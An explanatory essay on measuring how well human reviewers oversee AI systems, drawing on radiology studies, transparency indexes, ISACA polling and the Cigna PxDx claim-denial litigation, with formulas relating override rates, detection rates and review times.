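# Measuring human oversight of AI alongside AI capability

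## What is AI oversight, and what would it mean to measure it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a recruiter checking an AI-ranked list of applicants before rejecting anyone, and a programmer reading AI-written code before it goes live. Employers and public bodies rely on such people as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Organisations seldom measure how well people do this job, although it is at least partly measurable. They put far more effort into capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do, usually with a fixed set of tasks and scored answers.

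When a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall, a program may mark a spot on the CT scan of the head where it detects bleeding. A radiologist then looks at the same images and decides whether the mark is right. The hospital can find plenty of figures on how well such a program performs. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial product on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. The product found 84% of the bleeds and correctly cleared 94.4% of the scans without one. In five earlier studies, the same software found between 68.2% and 92.3% of the bleeds. The residents in Geneva, doctors in training who read the scans first, found 96.4%.

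The senior radiologist who signs the final report has no such score, because the study treated that report as the correct answer. A colleague reviewed the scans that the program had flagged and found no bleed that the senior radiologists had missed, but this review could not reveal a bleed that everyone missed. The radiologists also never saw the program's output, so the study cannot show how well they would have checked it.

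*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), a larger study in Moscow, reports accuracy for both the AI and the radiologists. Three commercial AI services processed 439,542 head scans from 67 medical organisations, and the radiologists could consult the results as they wrote their reports. Two experts then decided which scans in a random sample of 3,409 showed a bleed. The AI was right on 90.1% of the sample and the radiologists on 99.5%. The radiologists' figure shows how often they were right about the patient, but measuring oversight requires knowing what they did on the scans where the AI was wrong.

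### The four results of a review

An AI output is either acceptable or wrong, and a reviewer either accepts it or rejects it. That gives four possible results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in these terms, borrowing from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The Moscow counts, rearranged to fit, look like this:

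| | Reviewer rejects the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Error caught: 338 | Error missed: 0 |
| AI output is right | Good output rejected: 16 | Good output passed: 3,055 |

The AI went wrong 338 times, with 45 missed bleeds and 293 bleeds that were not there. The radiologists' reports were right on every one of those scans. On 16 others the AI was right and the radiologists were wrong. Three rates follow from the table:

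- The base rate of errors, *b*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them: 338 of 3,409, or 9.9%.
- The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches: 338 of 338, or 100%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects: 16 of 3,071, or 0.5%.

Only the base rate describes the AI. A radiologist who copied the AI's answer on every scan would have been right 90.1% of the time but would have had a detection rate of zero.

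An escaped error is one that passes review and takes effect. Escaped errors make up a share *b* × (1 − *d*) of all outputs. If an AI system errs on 10% of its outputs and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 1% of outputs contain escaped errors. If a better system errs on 1% of its outputs and the reviewer approves everything unread, the share is also 1%. Someone who counted only the resulting harm could not tell these two workplaces apart, although the second has no protection if its system gets worse.

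The 100% detection rate deserves some suspicion. The Moscow radiologists were free to ignore the AI, and many of the 338 "catches" may be independent readings by doctors who never looked at its output. The two experts saw both the original report and the AI result before they ruled, which may have biased them towards their colleagues' view. They dropped the scans they could not agree on, which were probably among the hardest. The sample also covers less than 1% of the scans the AI processed.

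All of this depends on ground truth, the correct answer against which a decision is scored. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* shows that the score can depend heavily on who supplies that answer. Two radiologists and three AI programs read 3,902 head scans. All five readers found no bleed on 3,517 of them. The other 385 went to adjudication, which confirmed 176 bleeds. The programs had flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed, and the second radiologist missed eight of those too. If the first radiologist's readings had been used as ground truth, all 24 would have counted as AI mistakes.

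Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the detection rate in particular. It does no harm when the machine is right, so a reviewer's overall accuracy can still look high. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Asking reviewers about their habits is a poor substitute for such a test. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, and only two said they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. Their answers are evidence of their attitude to the tool, but don't show how many of its errors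 they catch.

### Oversight on paper and oversight in effect

Oversight quality means how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can exist on paper and still do little to reduce either. For example, between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the authority to override it, so an inspector who asked whether a human could change the result would have been correctly told yes. But according to the EDPS, advisers also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

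Much of that failure arose at levels of the organisation above the individual adviser. Governance effectiveness is whether an organisation's policies, roles and decision rights for AI change what happens, and oversight is one part of it. A reviewer may spot every error and still not change any outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while actual control weakens. One check it proposes is to look back at whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

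The most developed definition of oversight came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, attended by 29 people, including computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as something people do deliberately, with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system is put to a particular use. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train people for it, and a bystander who happens to notice a problem doesn't count. "Sufficiently" is harder to define. The seminar's legal working group, whose discussion appears in *Challenges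 of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), concluded that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. The lowest is handover, in which the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the program cannot read images blurred by a patient's movement. The second is error detection, in which the human has to notice that a confident answer from the AI is wrong. In Geneva, the program marked a calcified artery as a bleed, and a reviewer would have had to recognise the mistake. The highest is synergy, in which people overrule the AI when it errs and rely on it when it is right, well enough that the pair outperforms either one alone.

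Synergy is a demanding standard. The Moscow radiologists missed 12 of the 1,101 bleeds in the sample. The AI had flagged all 12, so an ideal pairing would have missed none. Khoruzhaya and colleagues could not establish why the radiologists did not use the flags. The study also had no comparison group working without the AI, so it does not show whether the AI improved the radiologists' performance.

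Oversight also happens in more than one place. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers and work through them for head scans:

- In the real-time layer, the reporting radiologist corrects the AI's output for one patient before anyone acts on it.
- In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers look at many cases together, weekly or monthly, for signs such as clusters of overrides or a drop in performance after a software update. They can restrict the AI's use or have it retrained.
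- In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers check the system against its approved use and can withdraw its certification.

The layers need different measures. A detection rate suits the first layer. The second depends on what the first records, because if radiologists ignore bad flags without recording it, the people looking for clusters of overrides will find none.

### Structure, process and outcome

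Health care faced a similar measurement problem long before AI. In *Evaluating the quality of medical care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging care by its structure, process and outcome. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* summarises structure as the conditions under which people provide care, such as staff and equipment, process as the activity itself, such as diagnosis and treatment, and outcomes as the resulting changes in people's health. Most of what an organisation might record about AI oversight fits into the same three categories.

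A structure indicator for the head scans would be whether a trained radiologist with the authority to overrule the AI is on duty for every shift. This is easy to check with a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests of people at work take far more resources. According to *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, Donabedian expected good structure to promote good process, and good process to produce good outcomes. That expectation is reasonable, but the Polish advisers show that good structure can fail to promote good process.

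Process indicators record what the reviewer did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, suggests having reviewers note their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, then counting how many decisions carry such a note. A note is good evidence that someone thought about the case independently, but it cannot show that they were right. A detection rate does measure correctness, by scoring the reviewer's action against ground truth. It still doesn't measure outcomes, since a radiologist may correct the AI an hour too late to help the patient.

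Outcome indicators concern the harm itself. For AI-generated research and development work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log each defect, its severity and when it was found: during review, after review but before production, or in production. A serious defect found during review is harm that the reviewer probably prevented, and one found in production is an escaped error. The log omits defects that nobody finds. More defects could also mean either worse reviewing or worse AI output, so the paper uses these figures alongside others to track the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Donabedian described the same difficulty in medicine in a 1988 passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. He pointed out that outcomes reflect everything that went into the care, so nobody can tell what went wrong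 without examining the process.

Research has not filled the gap either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies, which mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. It also finds that studies of how people oversee AI in real workplaces are only beginning.

### What an effective reviewer needs

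If a detection rate is low, the next step is to find out why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer four conditions a reviewer has to meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that a person can reliably prevent a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if that person knows about the risk and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to.

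These four conditions define effectiveness by properties of the reviewer, whereas the Dagstuhl definition uses the harm avoided, so the two may give different results. A reviewer who meets all four conditions will prevent very little harm if the AI hardly ever errs, and a careless one may stop a disaster by luck. The conditions are therefore better suited to diagnosing weak oversight than to scoring oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. They derived the conditions by argument, and say that considerable empirical research is needed to find out which workplace factors support which condition.

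Causal power means that the reviewer's actions can change the system or its effects. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Causal power is the easiest of the four conditions to observe, because an inspector can press the stop button or check whether a sample of rejected outputs stayed rejected.

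Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends auditing decision records for missing information, which shows whether the reviewer had the evidence. Only the reviewer's performance can show whether they understood it. One way to test this is to plant an error among the items under review and check whether the reviewer catches it.

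A reviewer with self-control can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines self-control, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. A camera can record a driver's eyes leaving the road, but it is much worse at detecting when someone is looking but not paying attention. If a reviewer catches a smaller share of planted errors as a shift goes on, that would be a strong hint of inattention.

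Fitting intentions are the hardest to observe. The reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. No log records what those employees wanted, but the targets could be checked, and an auditor can also find out whether people get into trouble for overriding a system.

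## How much is measured about models, and how much about oversight?

Developers publish scores for their AI models with almost every release, but organisations hardly ever publish a detection rate for their reviewers. The best current count is in *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

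The chapter has two tables covering the same seven models. One lists nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix bugs in real software. The other lists nine benchmarks for "responsible AI", a label that takes in safety, fairness, privacy and several other concerns. A tick means that the developer reported a score. The ticks add up as follows:

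| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

The seven developers filled 57% of the cells in the capability table and 8% of those in the responsible AI table. Six of them reported capability results, which fits Stanford HAI's statement that almost all frontier developers do, but their reporting is patchier than that statement suggests. The developers of Llama and Mistral left most of their capability cells blank, and xAI, which makes Grok, filled none in either table.

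An empty cell doesn't necessarily mean that a company did no testing. It may have tested its model for bias with its own method, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that the big developers run internal evaluations and safety tests. They rarely publish the results in a form that lets outsiders compare models. All seven models in the tables date from 2025, and most of their developers have released newer ones since.

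### What a full table would leave out

Even if developers filled in all 63 responsible-AI cells, the table would not show how well people catch AI errors, because no person reviews a model's output in any of the nine tests. BBQ measures how far a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions. Cybench measures how well a model can hack, which makes it as much a capability test as a safety test. MakeMePay measures whether a model can persuade another AI model to hand over money. At best, a full table would help an employer estimate the base rate of errors. A developer could not publish the detection rate, because it depends on the employer's own staff.

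The chapter includes "human oversight and contestability", one of the dimensions that Stanford HAI added to its framework in this edition. The definition covers meaningful human involvement in decisions, including the ability to challenge or override them. In the example given, an employer that screens job applicants with AI must have a person review every adverse decision and give candidates a clear way to ask for reconsideration. But the chapter contains no measure of any of this, such as how many rejections a person actually reviewed, how many they reversed or how many appeals succeeded. Stanford HAI says that gaps in measurement limit the discussion.

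Two other sets of figures in the chapter come closer to measuring oversight. The first is from the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submitted cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some were errors that reviewers missed, but many others were scams in which nobody was supposed to be reviewing anything, such as the fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong that fraudsters used to get money from his fans. The count also isn't adjusted for how much people use AI. If they used it twice as much, and the AI and its reviewers stayed exactly as good, we would expect the number of incidents to double.

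The second is a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, which left out China. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. In 2025, 71% said they were actively mitigating the risk of inaccurate output, but the figures do not measure whether the mitigation worked. The survey's one judgement of performance is leaders' rating of how well their organisation responded to AI incidents. The share who chose "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. Their organisations may have become worse at responding, or leaders may have learned how hard it is from handling more incidents, since among organisations that had any, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

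This tilt towards the model is at least three years old. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They sorted the evaluations into three layers:

- The capability layer covers the AI system itself, mainly its outputs and to a lesser degree its training data.
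- The human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system.
- The systemic layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

Most of the evaluations were in the capability layer, and the other two kinds were rare. Weidinger and colleagues thought this was partly because the evaluations that companies disclosed in large model announcements at the time focused on capability. They did not claim their collection was complete, and it is too old to serve as a current count.

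Their human-interaction layer also covers much more than oversight. It includes how well a programmer does with an AI assistant and whether someone in a laboratory might follow an AI's instructions and accidentally assemble a dangerous compound. Researchers could run many studies of users within that layer and still learn little about reviewers.

### What staff know about their organisation's oversight

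A poll can measure what the benchmarks miss by asking people who work alongside the systems. ISACA, an international association for professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, polled 681 such professionals in Europe between 6 and 22 February 2026. In the poll, 40% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and a further 26% said people review decisions afterwards. Most (59%) did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, while 21% said it could do so within half an hour. Only 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators.

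The worldwide answers, from more than 3,400 respondents, are similar. According to ISACA, 36% said humans approve most actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when alerted to a possible problem. Another 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system.

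ISACA planned to publish the full results in May. Its newsletter on the results repeats the 56% figure and includes a comment that an organisation that cannot say who can halt an AI process, and how fast, is less resilient than it may look on paper. ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what’s really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026), which presents the full poll, includes an expert's comment that only 38% of organisations have comprehensive AI policies. Neither publication gives a figure for how many errors reviewers catch.

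The 40% figure measures whether an oversight arrangement exists, regardless of how well people carry it out. A manager who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading anything counts towards it as much as a careful one. The question about halting a system is more revealing, because it concerns people's power to change what the system does. But a "don't know" answer may reflect only the respondent's role. A privacy officer may have no idea how fast the operations team could switch a system off, even if that team rehearses it every month.

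ISACA overinterprets the European answers. In its press release, it suggests that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for over half an hour. But of the 41% who did not answer "don't know", about half said their organisation could halt a system within that time. Those respondents may be wrong, since they reported only what they believed and nobody timed a shutdown. The poll also counts people rather than organisations, so several respondents may share an employer. ISACA, which provides training and credentials in these fields, concludes that organisations need more people with such expertise.

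The poll is still useful because auditors and security staff are the people most likely to hear the results if an organisation regularly tests its reviewers or its stop button. Many of them don't know, which suggests that such tests are uncommon or that the results aren't widely shared.

### What the company scorecards reward

Outside groups also grade AI companies directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

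Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the team made several indicators stricter. The mix of companies also changed. Only seven prepared their own transparency reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. The 18-point drop therefore cannot all be attributed to greater secrecy. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

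One of the 100 indicators, "oversight mechanism", concerns whether the developer has an internal or external body that reviews core issues before a model's release. This is a structure indicator in Donabedian's sense, so a committee that has approved every model would satisfy it as well as one that has blocked some.

Two other indicators come closer to measuring performance. A company can earn a point for publishing statistics on how it enforces its rules for users, and another for evaluating and disclosing the effect of the safeguards it adds late in training. Enforcement statistics show that the company acted, but not whether it acted in the right cases. The second indicator concerns safeguards inside the model, so it measures the model rather than human oversight.

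Developers in the index also scored slightly higher for monitoring after release than for capabilities, averaging 43% and 40% of the available points in the breakdown that Stanford HAI reproduces. This complicates the claim that companies are open about capability and closed about everything else. To get full marks on capabilities, a developer has to publish enough code and prompts for outsiders to rerun its tests. The monitoring points are for things like bug bounties, incident-reporting procedures and user feedback channels, all of which a company could have without knowing how often its own reviewers miss something.

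The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

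These grades combine measures of whether something exists with measures of how well it performs. The "current harms" area includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks, which measure how models perform. The indicators closest to human oversight mostly cover whether something is in place. One covers whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when its own staff use its models, and another covers whether it has clear owners for each risk and independent oversight. A few indicators also cover a company's record, such as how it responded to serious incidents and how it has treated whistleblowers.

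The index also gives credit for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI system helps people cause harm. Experiments with human participants are therefore already an accepted part of AI safety testing. But none of the 37 indicators covers equivalent experiments on reviewers, such as measuring how many of a model's errors they catch.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that merely says little about them. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, so nobody can trace a C in governance to a particular safeguard. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did.

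### How good are the model scores?

AI models are tested often, but their scores regularly fall short on validity, which is how well a score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. The most basic problem is that a model may have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score may show only that it memorized the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

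Some tests do not measure what they are named after. Weidinger and colleagues describe a measure of harmful stereotyping based on which words a language model associated with each other. Some of the word pairs were harmless, including "Norwegian" and "salmon".

Others give results that hold only under the conditions of the test. One test of common-sense reasoning exists in both standard Slovenian and the dialect of Cerkno, a small town. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-5 scored 99.8% in standard Slovenian and 88.6% in the dialect. Mistral Medium 3.1 fell from 90.0% to 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. The two models would have seemed fairly similar from their standard Slovenian scores alone.

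The same name can also refer to very different quantities. On one leaderboard, which measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles, an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a "hallucination rate" of 5.3%. On another, which uses 6,000 difficult knowledge questions and allows models to decline to answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a "hallucination rate" of 82%. The two rates are not comparable, and an employer could not tell from either one alone how often the model will be wrong at work.

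Even a sound test becomes less useful as models improve. On HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety benchmarks, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, so the test now separates them only slightly. Good scores can also depend on users not trying to get around a system's safeguards. On another safety benchmark, nearly every system did worse when testers deliberately tried to do so.

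These faults weaken the claim that capability is well understood. They also show an advantage of shared tests, since outsiders found the harmless word pairs only because they could inspect the tests. Outsiders cannot check a detection rate that an organisation never calculated or never published.

Some measurements of oversight do exist. The Moscow and mammogram studies both scored radiologists on cases where the AI was wrong. Anthropic has tested human reviewers, and several leading AI companies disclose something about their own oversight. Other organisations may score their reviewers and keep the results private. The counts above would miss these results because they rely on public documents, what companies choose to disclose and what staff happen to know.

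AI capability and human oversight are both tracked, though imperfectly. Most leading developers publish their models' scores on shared tests, and outsiders can compare and criticise them, although reporting is uneven and the tests are flawed. Public counts of human oversight mostly record whether a committee, policy or approval step exists, and what staff believe about it. None of these counts includes a detection rate or a shared test that would let two organisations compare their reviewers.

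## What do approval rates, override rates and review times show?

Most organisations that send AI output to a person for approval already hold some data on how that person works. Review software usually stores who decided each case, when, and what they chose. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work shared between people and AI agents, lets a reviewer approve a draft, reject it with a reason, edit it, abstain or escalate. It also keeps the AI's draft alongside the person's final version. From records like these an organisation can calculate:

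- the approval rate and the override rate, which are the shares of AI outputs that reviewers accept, and that they reject or change
- the time per decision
- the share of items that reviewers opened before deciding
- how often cases get escalated, and how quickly someone picks them up
- the reasons reviewers give
- how much these figures vary from one reviewer to another

Approval rates, override rates and review times are easy to collect. They can sometimes prove that no review took place, but not that a reviewer catches errors, because an ordinary log doesn't contain the right answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats approval times, edit rates and rejection rates as evidence that human approval is real, but also calls for checking the quality of a sample of reviews.

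### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A reviewer's rejections include wrong outputs that they caught and good outputs that they mistook for wrong ones. Let *p* be the base rate of errors (written *b* above), *H* the detection rate (*d* above) and *F* the false-alarm rate. *H* and *F*, for hits and false alarms, are the usual letters in signal detection theory. Wrong outputs make up a share *p* of the total, and the reviewer rejects a fraction *H* of them. Good outputs make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the reviewer rejects a fraction *F* of those. Therefore:

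override rate = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The log supplies only the left-hand side, and there are three unknowns on the right. Suppose that 2% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, and that two reviewers each see 10,000 of them:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *H* | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Good outputs rejected, out of 9,800 | 118 | 284 |
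| Total rejections | 298 | 304 |
| Override rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 180 |

B lets through nine times as many errors as A, but nobody could tell that from the log, where B looks slightly more vigilant, if anything. Both approve about 97% of what they review, roughly the approval rate among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Real data has the same ambiguity. The Moscow radiologists' reports differed from the AI's answer on 354 of 3,409 scans, an override rate of 10.4%. Radiologists who caught none of the AI's 338 errors and wrongly rejected 354 of its correct answers would have had the same rate.

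High approval rates are just as hard to interpret. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and the EDPS reports that officers frequently followed its recommendations. The EDPS considers a decision automated in effect if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. But an approval rate doesn't show why people agreed. Officers who studied every file and agreed with the tool each time would have left the same log as officers who always deferred to it.

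### What a review is worth

The override rate also leaves out what mistakes cost. Let *L* be the loss from an escaped error, *K* the cost of a wrong rejection and *R* the cost of reviewing one case. Compared with letting every output through, a reviewer saves *L* on each error caught, wastes *K* on each good output rejected, and costs *R* every time:

net value per case = *pHL* − (1 − *p*)*FK* − *R*

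If *L* = $1,000, *K* = $20 and *R* = $1, the three terms for reviewer A are $18.00, $0.24 and $1.00, so each review is worth about $16.80. For reviewer B they are $2.00, $0.57 and $1.00, so each review is worth about $0.40. Each of A's reviews is worth nearly forty times as much as one of B's, even though their override rates match.

The formula assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss, which is true only if the reviewer's correction is better than what the AI produced. It also treats all errors as equally serious. A hospital would not want a reviewer who caught 180 spelling mistakes and missed one fatal dose, so it should calculate *H* and *L* separately for each kind of error when errors differ a lot in severity.

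The value of a review also depends on how often the AI errs. At these prices, even A's reviews cost more than they save once the base rate falls below about 0.14%. If an escaped error cost $100,000, A's reviews would still be well worth paying for at that base rate. An organisation therefore can't judge from the log alone whether review is worthwhile. It also needs estimates of how often the AI errs and how much harm those errors do.

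### What review time can prove

If someone approves a ten-page document in two seconds, we can tell they have not read it without knowing whether the document was any good. To judge this, we need to know the least time in which a competent person could take in the material. An organisation can find this minimum by timing careful reviewers on sample cases. It varies a lot between tasks. For example, a programmer needs only about a second to properly approve a command that lists the files in a folder.

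Average review times can be misleading, because one long review can offset many instant ones. If a proper review takes at least *m* seconds and the average is *t* seconds, at most a fraction *t*/*m* of the cases were properly reviewed. For example, if the average is 15 seconds and a proper review takes at least a minute, at least three quarters of the cases did not get one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and tracking how many items are waiting. If a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, it recommends taking the action out of the approval queue and letting the system act within set limits. That at least avoids presenting a formality as a safeguard. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, calls such formalities "ceremonial review" and reports repeated warnings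 in the literature that they arise when reviewers have too much work or the AI's output is fluent enough.

A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else, or may have worked hard at the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people doing programming tasks with an AI agent, separates three kinds of oversight that a single time measurement can't distinguish. "Perceived" oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked, "behavioral" oversight is the checking that an observer could see, and "effective" oversight is whether they found and dealt with the defect. A log records only part of the visible checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran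 generic checks that were not designed to expose the fault.

Comparing a reviewer's slow decisions with their fast ones doesn't show whether the extra time helps. Difficult cases take longer and probably lead to more errors, so the slow decisions could be worse on average even if the extra time improved them.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented example of how much review time can establish. More than a decade before 2023, Cigna adopted a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary for the diagnosis code on the bill. If so, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can sign a denial. A medical director who approves the software's output is therefore denying the patient's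 claim.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through the PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. According to a company scorecard, a single medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Even eight-hour days spent on nothing else would have allowed only about ten seconds per claim.

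Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. Cigna's longer rebuttal says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. The review happens after patients have been treated, and a denied claim can be appealed or resubmitted with a different code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually, with no more than 50 sent at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing with statements from both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the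 diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The software paid the claims in the 94% without the doctors, so that figure is not their approval rate. To describe the doctors' work, we would need to know how often they refused to sign a denial the software proposed. Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's rebuttal gives that rate.

If the 1.2-second average is right, very few of these claims got an individual review. Even if the short check Cigna describes takes only ten seconds, at most 12% of the claims can have had one. Review times don't show whether the denials were wrong, and the rate of wrong PxDx denials is not public. Appeals are a poor guide to that rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an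 outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a plan promising a medical director's decision cannot be read to let an algorithm decide while the director merely "pushes the button". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

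This was a partial win for the patients. The judge dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six also lost their other claims, because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they offered no evidence that it had. The other three could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. At that stage a judge generally assumes that a complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors spent or what they looked at.

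The case is still going, as is a similar one in Connecticut. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the patients file their request to proceed as a class action by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. Under the schedule then in force, the trial was to start on 30 November 2027.

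### When the logs are informative

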